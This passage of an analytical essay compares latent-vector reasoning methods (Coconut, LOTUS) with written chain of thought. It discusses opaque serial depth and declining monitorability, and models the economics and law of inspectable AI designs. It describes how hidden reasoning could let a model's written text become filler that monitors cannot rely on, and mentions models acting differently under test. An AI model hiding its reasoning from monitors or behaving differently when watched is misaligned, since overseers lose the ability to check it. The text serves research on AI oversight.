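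Unlike the extra compute for weight-sparse training, this extra compute can be limited to requests where a bad plan would do real damage, such as those that let a model move money. On the hardest problems, however, no smaller model reaches the frontier model's answer however long it writes, so a developer who uses one gives up capability as well as compute.

### Coconut feeds back vectors instead of words

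An ordinary language model uses its last hidden state to choose a token, then discards that state and feeds only the token back in. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so each written token carries at most 16 bits, while even its smallest version has a hidden state of 768 numbers. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta (2024) fed the hidden state itself back in as the next input instead of the token. They called this method Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought".

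They first trained GPT-2 on written solutions. Then they replaced the first written step with one or two vectors, later the second, and so on until only the answer remained in words. They tested the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and on ProsQA, a logic puzzle in which the model must find a path through statements such as "every shumpus is a rempus".

| | GSM8K | Tokens or vectors | ProsQA | Tokens or vectors |
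|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 25.0 | 77.5% | 49.4 |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 8.2 | 97.0% | 14.2 |
| Coconut's schedule, with "pause" tokens for vectors | 24.1% | 2.2 | 96.6% | 8.2 |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 2.2 | 76.7% | 8.2 |

On maths, Coconut scored nearly nine points lower than written reasoning but took about a third of the time. It beat written reasoning on ProsQA, but pause tokens, which are identical filler tokens that carry no intermediate results in the text, did just as well as Coconut there. The gradual training schedule therefore explains the win more than the vectors do.

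The vectors do seem to hold several possible next steps at once, whereas a written chain has to commit to one. When Hao and colleagues made the model switch back to words partway through a ProsQA problem, it spread its probability over several steps, as if it were exploring them side by side.

Coconut scaled badly. Compared with answering without reasoning, it raised accuracy on GSM8K from 26.0 to 31.7 percent with Llama 3.2-3B, but only from 42.2 to 43.6 percent with Llama 3-8B. Hao and colleagues suggest that the switch to vectors is harder for larger models because they have had so much training on language. The method also depends on training with written reasoning. GPT-2 trained on the vectors directly, without the written solutions, scored 14.4 percent, slightly worse than the model that answered without reasoning.

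### LOTUS nearly catches up

Later vector methods matched written reasoning in GPT-2 but fell behind it in larger models. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) reports that one of the best of these methods trailed written reasoning by 9.2 points in a model with three billion parameters. The paper's own method, LOTUS, closes most of that gap.

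LOTUS puts 150 blank positions between the question and the answer, in six blocks of 25, one block for each reasoning step. It runs the whole model over these positions six times, adding the previous result to the input each time, and then writes the answer from the resulting vectors. During training, the model also has to predict the matching token of a written solution at every position, using its ordinary output layer. This trains the vectors on text that the model never has to write.

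With Llama-3.2-3B, LOTUS scored 70.0 percent on GSM8K and written reasoning scored 71.5 percent. On three other maths sets, LOTUS averaged 63.9 percent and written reasoning 62.1 percent, though LOTUS was a point behind on the hardest set. LOTUS finished its reasoning 2.5 times as fast as written reasoning. When the written solutions used full sentences instead of bare equations, the two methods were about equally accurate and LOTUS was nearly seven times as fast.

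Those speeds may overstate LOTUS's advantage. LOTUS does about 900 token-sized computations per problem, while a written solution in Hao and colleagues' maths tests took about 25 tokens. LOTUS is still faster because a processor serving one request has idle capacity and can handle 150 positions almost as quickly as one. Fan and colleagues measured its speed with one request at a time. A company that runs many users' requests on each processor at once has less spare capacity, so the advantage could shrink or even reverse.

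An inspector can read some of what LOTUS's vectors hold. When the output layer is applied to the finished vectors, it ranks the correct written token first 71 percent of the time, and valid alternative steps often appear too. But the answer depends on the vectors, not the decoded text, so the text may omit something the vectors hold, as with a Large Concept Model. Without the written solutions as targets, LOTUS's score fell to 63.3 percent, which gives developers a performance reason to keep the vectors close to text, at least for now.

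The problems are all grade-school arithmetic, and 99 percent of them need six steps or fewer. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) extends the study of such vectors to models with eight billion parameters, which is still small, and reports that researchers can steer them. The theoretical results are more promising than the experimental ones. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that a looped transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly, can do any deterministic computation that written reasoning can, in the same number of steps.

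### Measuring what a model can leave unwritten

Researchers at Google DeepMind turned the argument about depth into a quantity. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something interpretable. Redwood Research proposes a specific and fairly permissive version, in which text counts as interpretable if the model first learned to produce it from human material and uses no extra symbols or vectors. For a standard transformer, the result is roughly

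$$D = \text{layers} \times \left(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 n\rceil + 17\right)$$

where d is the size of the hidden state and n the length of the text. With 80 layers, a hidden state of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives 80 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 6,880. Each written token resets the count, so the figure is the same however long the model reasons.

| Version of the same 80-layer model | Opaque serial depth |
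|---|---|
| Writes its reasoning, at any length | 6,880 |
| Runs every layer twice for each token | about 13,800 |
| Reasons through 1,000 vectors, as Coconut does | about 6.9 million |

Redwood Research estimates that no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 on this measure. A developer can calculate it before training starts, but it doesn't show whether the text has become garbled, since ordinary reinforcement learning leaves the number unchanged.

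### Where leading models stood in late 2026

The leading public models still reasoned in text in late 2026, but their developers reported that this text was getting harder to use. In June, Anthropic described the reasoning text of its Claude Mythos 5 model as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a system card reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability (The Stack, *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) both point to a general weakening of the properties that let monitors oversee models.

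Astra also raised the architectural worry about a commercial product. Shortly before its release, the news site The Information reported that part of the model uses recurrent depth, meaning it runs some layers more than once before producing a token. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, reported fears that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

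Looped models still write out their reasoning. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, explains that looping adds hidden computation before each token, as extra layers would. A looped model may therefore need to write fewer steps, as may any larger model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of the company's current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that written reasoning was becoming less readable for reasons that didn't depend on architecture.

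Redwood Research calculates that even doubling a model's depth by looping equals years of growth at the usual pace. It considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth having contributed to Astra's decline, though the cause is unclear. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who worries that OpenAI might have set the number of loops low and be able to increase it easily. Another post, *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, identifies a gap in Korbak and colleagues' argument. In some looped designs, the early layers at a new token can read what the deepest layers stored at previous tokens. Information can then pass from deep layers back to early ones without going through the text, so the written words could be filler. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra works this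 way.

The commercial case for many loops is also uncertain. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less compute. But an AI-written literature summary in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* refers to a long-standing finding that extra parameters help more than extra loops at equal compute. According to that summary, published loop counts have fallen as models have grown, from an average of 32 in a 3.5-billion-parameter model to two in the largest, which has 20 billion parameters.

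OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra calls preserving monitorability "a core goal" of the company's research and says that OpenAI also needs ways to audit models without relying on their reasoning text. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers, all else equal, to prefer architectures that need written reasoning until interpretability tools offer similar insight. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that Pachocki was himself one of the 41 authors who asked developers to document a move to unreadable architectures. Redwood Research now wants companies to report, with outside verification, how much unwritten reasoning their designs allow.

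None of these statements commits a company to accept a slower or weaker model to keep its reasoning readable. The qualifier "all else equal" excludes cases where that trade-off arises.

### Confirmation of the bitter lesson, with one loose end

Written reasoning is a readable plan that resembles the way people work through a problem. It has beaten answering without written steps on hard tasks, and every leading developer uses it. Although this success may at first look like a counterexample to Sutton, it fits his argument because training supplies the content of the reasoning and more computation allows more steps. Written reasoning also raised capability from the start, whereas designs that use sentence vectors or named concepts reduced it and needed some other benefit to justify their use.

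The human knowledge in a written chain of thought is the language itself. Sutton's argument suggests that human language should help at first and then limit models once training can find a better medium. The evidence so far is mixed. Vector methods fell further behind written reasoning as models grew, the opposite of what he would predict, until LOTUS nearly matched it at three billion parameters by imitating written steps. His case would be much stronger if a later method learned good vectors by reinforcement learning alone, without written solutions to copy.

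Scale also changes how much of its reasoning a model has to write down. Pachocki and colleagues found that models with lower pretraining loss reason better without writing. As models improve, they will complete more tasks in a single pass, and on those tasks an overseer will depend on the model's habit of writing out reasoning it doesn't need to write. Developers will presumably keep giving models problems too long for one pass, so some written reasoning should last as long as text remains the best way to carry intermediate results.

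We don't know whether developers would keep it after that, because they have never had to choose. On Fan and colleagues' short maths problems, requiring written equations would already make each answer take about twice as long.

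## Whether developers would accept a cost for inspectability alone

Sentence vectors, named concepts and sparse weights have so far lowered a model's performance or raised the compute it needs. A developer who adopts one of these designs so that people can inspect the model has to decide how much lost performance or extra compute to accept. People usually predict that competition will keep developers from accepting either.

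The argument that developers wouldn't choose inspectability for its own sake is that buyers mostly choose a model by its capabilities and price. An inspectable model is somewhat weaker than an ordinary one trained with the same compute, or equally strong but released later. Rivals can skip inspectability, so a developer who includes it loses customers to them. The lost revenue would have helped fund the next model, so the gap may widen. Other developers foresee this and don't build inspectable models.

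Each step of the argument can fail. Some buyers may pay extra for a model they can check. Inspectability may reduce capability only slightly, as Guide Labs says it does for Steerling-8B, and a law could stop rivals from skipping it. The argument also assumes the developer gets too little in return, which is false if readable plans make a model much easier to debug or sell. Whether any of these effects defeats the argument depends on its size, so a formal model helps.

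### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest to build the first very powerful AI. The model covers safety precautions in general. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ, with all values equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so taking precautions puts a team at a disadvantage. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

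A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all of them start at the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s·e more to it than letting a rival win. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases the risk of disaster is now higher by ε. The team stops cutting precautions when the gain and the loss balance:

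$$\frac{s\,e}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. More rivals or more enmity makes them less careful. A larger μ makes them more careful, because differences in skill then matter more than what a team can gain by cutting precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ = 2, which means that the largest possible difference in skill is twice what complete safety costs:

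| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, so a team that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. Because of public benchmarks, today's AI companies are probably closer to this case than to one in which teams know nothing about capabilities.

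Under the model, companies will adopt an inspectable design if the capability they lose by doing so is small compared with the ordinary differences in skill between them. A company with a long lead can accept a larger loss than one without.

There is some evidence that AI companies trade precautions for speed. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises a New York Times report about the months before a security breach at the AI company Hugging Face. According to the report, OpenAI ignored staff concerns about model security, and executives called for faster testing, which then lacked appropriate security checks.

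But the model fits the AI market poorly. It has a single winner, whereas an AI company that is a few months behind still has customers. And in the model, precautions benefit a team only if it wins, while an inspectable AI system could be useful to its developer every day.

### Two developers and a five-month delay

Suppose that developers A and B each earn 10 billion dollars a year (an invented figure), and that a readable design would put either of them five months behind. A 5 percent higher loss would cause about that much delay if the loss has no floor and training methods improve sixfold a year.

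Each month of delay reduces a developer's yearly revenue by 200 million dollars if its rival isn't delayed. Of this, 40 million is lost because customers buy less of a weaker product, and 160 million goes to the rival. If both developers are equally late, customers have no reason to switch, so each developer loses only the 40 million. A five-month delay therefore reduces a developer's yearly revenue by 1 billion dollars if it adopts the design alone and by 200 million if both adopt it.

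In return, inspectability is worth v dollars a year to each developer through quicker debugging, better control, lower legal exposure and extra sales. With v at 500 million, yearly profits change as follows, in millions of dollars:

| | B readable | B ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| A readable | A +300, B +300 | A −500, B +800 |
| A ordinary | A +800, B −500 | A 0, B 0 |

Whatever B does, A earns 500 million more with an ordinary model, and the same is true of B. Neither adopts the readable design, although each would gain 300 million if both did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it exists for any v between 200 million and 1 billion. Outside that range, the companies' interests and their choices agree:

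| Value of v | Without a rule | With a rule that both must adopt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | Neither adopts | Each loses 100 million |
| 500 million | Neither adopts | Each gains 300 million |
| 1.2 billion | Both adopt, and each gains 1 billion | No change |

Both companies should welcome a shared requirement if v is 500 million, but they would oppose it if v is 100 million. Even then, a government might be right to impose it, because v excludes the harm an unnoticed bad plan does to everyone else.

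Better engineering can make the rule unnecessary. If researchers cut the delay from five months to two, adopting the design alone would cost a company 400 million dollars, less than the 500 million it would gain, so both companies would adopt the design voluntarily.

The companies may also value inspectability differently. If A sells mainly to hospitals and values it at 1.2 billion, while B sells to consumers and values it at 100 million, A adopts alone and still has a net gain of 200 million. Readable models could survive this way in part of the market without spreading to the rest.

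Inspectability might also be worth more to each developer once both have it, for instance because auditors could use the same tools on both models. Suppose it is worth 700 million to a developer who adopts it alone and 1.1 billion to each if both do. Neither wants to adopt it first, because the first adopter would lose 300 million. But once B has adopted it, A gains 900 million by following and only 800 million by keeping an ordinary model. A temporary rule requiring inspectability could therefore have a permanent effect, because neither company would want to go back after the rule expired.

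A rule works less well if it doesn't cover every competitor. Suppose a third company, in another country, keeps its ordinary model and takes 160 million dollars from each of A and B for every month they are late. With v at 500 million, the rule now costs each of them 500 million a year. They gain from the rule only if the outsider takes less than 60 million a month from each.

### What Moonshot gave up

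The Chinese lab Moonshot would be outside a rule that applied only in the United States, yet it has voluntarily given up some capability. In October 2026 it removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone would be able to download. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released model solved 81 percent. DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7 percent, so the cuts put Moonshot behind a competitor it would otherwise have beaten.

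Moonshot's cuts show that developers sometimes give up an ability their rivals keep, but Moonshot reduced this ability because it was itself dangerous. Giving up capability for inspectability takes away abilities that customers want, and it makes nobody safer until someone reads the model's plans and acts on them.

Moonshot also kept the general coding skills it sells when it removed hacking data from the training text and the reinforcement-learning exercises, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). It promoted the model with a score of 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just below Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 and well above GPT-6 Astra at 58.2. Even at hacking, the released model was far better than its predecessor, which had solved 33.3 percent of the tasks.

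The company's stated reason was that it didn't want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. It may also have had political reasons. A week earlier, China had proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware, and in July the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. None of these pressures relates to reading a model's plans, and the cuts made Kimi K3.1 Pro no easier to inspect.

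Moonshot was willing to change its architecture when that saved compute. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* describes two new components in the earlier Kimi K3, one that makes attention more efficient on long inputs and one that lets each layer draw selectively on earlier layers. Together with a sparser mixture-of-experts design and better training methods and data, these components made training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for the previous model. A lab that can redesign attention in a model with nearly three trillion parameters could presumably add a readable planning unit if it had a reason to.

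The readable architectures with a known capability penalty, such as weight-sparse transformers, Large Concept Models and Steerling-8B, come from research projects and a startup. In none of these cases did a leading developer ship a less capable architecture in its main product to make it readable. Such a product may still exist, since these are only a few cases and companies keep much of their design work secret. OpenAI reportedly used recurrent depth in Astra, which was a move away from readability.

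### What the EU AI Act requires

Law could give developers the reason they lack to accept a cost for inspectability. The most relevant wording in the European Union's AI Act is in its rules for high-risk systems, which include those used for credit scoring and hiring. Developers must make these systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 13*. The duty takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses in the law's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I, according to the AI Act Documents edition of *Article 13*.

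This wording covers a model's outputs but not its internals. The developer must also supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and human oversight. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output only "where applicable", which suggests that a system without this ability could still comply. A bank that scores loan applicants with a model has to know what a score means, how often it is wrong and when to distrust it, and the bank can learn all of this without anyone reading the model's hidden activations.

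*Recital 72*, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, goes somewhat further by saying that developers should design high-risk systems so that deployers can understand how they work. Someone who wanted the law to favour readable architectures could cite it, but it doesn't name any architecture, and a developer could respond with good documentation or a post-hoc tool.

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which other companies build products on. Prighter's *Annex XI* lists what the developers of these models must document, including the architecture and the number of parameters. The European Commission's *Recital 101* explains that companies building on the models need to understand them well. However, a developer can meet a duty to describe a model's architecture even if that architecture is not interpretable.

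Post-hoc tools could therefore probably meet any demand for explanation that the Act creates. Julius Adebayo, who runs Guide Labs, argues that their explanations are often worthless. His essay *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024, updated March 2026) describes a test of 15 methods that mark which parts of an image most influenced a classifier. The methods produced plausible explanations even after researchers replaced the classifier's last layer with random numbers.

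Article 13 does not require proof that an explanation reflects what the model computed. If regulators required it, some of these methods would fail, and built-in structure would be worth more. Steerling-8B would also have trouble meeting a strict requirement, because its scores depend partly on unnamed concepts and an unexplained residual.

### Auditors, internal controls and lawsuits

The United States has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed an accord with President Trump. It calls for each company to have controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess them, and a board committee to oversee the work (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

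A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that the companies agreed in December to form the teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Duball found no enforcement mechanism either, only Trump's description of the accord as "morally binding".

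The reported terms don't mention model architecture. An auditor's job is to judge whether a company's controls work, which doesn't require a readable architecture. The auditor can test the model, look through logs and check that staff fix the problems they find.

Government testers already work in a similar way. In an evaluation published by the US standards agency NIST, US and UK testers assessed Kimi K3 by watching what it did. They set it to attack a simulated company network, and it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. They also found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits.

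If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, behavioural tests are weaker, and an auditor worried about this would want to look inside the model. Anthropic has already used natural language autoencoders for this purpose on an ordinary model. An auditor could ask for the same kind of tool, or for the model's written reasoning, before asking any company to change its architecture.

The accord could still matter because it brings rivals together. Mascellino reports that the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and that the accord allows for the measures to become law eventually. If they agreed to limit how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, none of the six would fall behind another by respecting the limit. But Moonshot and DeepSeek haven't signed, so they could still gain an advantage by ignoring it. The minimum standards due in January will be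 an early sign of whether any signatory thinks they should cover model design.

Lawsuits could change the value of inspectability more than the accord does. Duball reports that Anthropic warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, and that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI can't defend itself by saying its system acted autonomously. If courts agree, developers will be liable for plans that nobody told their models to make, and catching those plans early will be worth more.

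Inspectability could also weaken a company's legal position. If the company stores readable plans and one of them describes the harm that followed, a court can see that the company had a chance to notice the danger. A developer with an unreadable model can argue that nobody could have known. Liability might therefore raise or lower v, depending on whether courts expect developers to inspect their models' plans.

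### The case that inspectability pays for itself

Adebayo argues that readable structure makes a model a better product rather than requiring a sacrifice, because its makers can find out why it did something and correct it directly. They can trace a bad answer to the training documents behind it, and they can turn a concept up or down without retraining. In one of his examples, turning up the relevant concept makes the model respond to a neutral prompt with text about tenant-landlord law.

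He supports this with one result from his own company. Suppressing the concepts responsible for harmful outputs in Steerling-8B cut the rate of those outputs from 80 percent to 29 percent, a larger drop than fine-tuning on 10,000 labelled examples produced. If this holds up for other faults, developers could fix some problems much faster than by retraining.

This is weak evidence about competition, though. No company could sell a general assistant that still produced harmful text 29 percent of the time under such a test, and the baseline of fine-tuning on 10,000 examples is modest compared with what leading developers do before release. Adebayo doesn't report how much the suppression affected ordinary answers, and in Guide Labs' other experiments, steering often lowered the quality of the text.

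The direct saving is also small. If each labelled example costs $50, 10,000 of them cost $500,000, while the five-month delay in the two-developer example costs $1 billion. Inspectability would have to make up the difference by preventing expensive incidents, attracting customers who would otherwise refuse to buy, or speeding up development. Faster development is the easiest of these to compare with the delay, since a month saved on debugging cancels a month of delay.

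A built-in planning unit's value to a developer is also limited to what it adds beyond post-hoc tools for ordinary models. Better post-hoc tools therefore lower that value, even if demand for inspection grows.

Developers could measure fairly cheaply how much a readable model adds beyond post-hoc tools. They could plant the same faults in a readable model and an ordinary one of equal capability, give the engineers working on the ordinary model the best post-hoc tools, and time how long each team takes to find and fix the faults.
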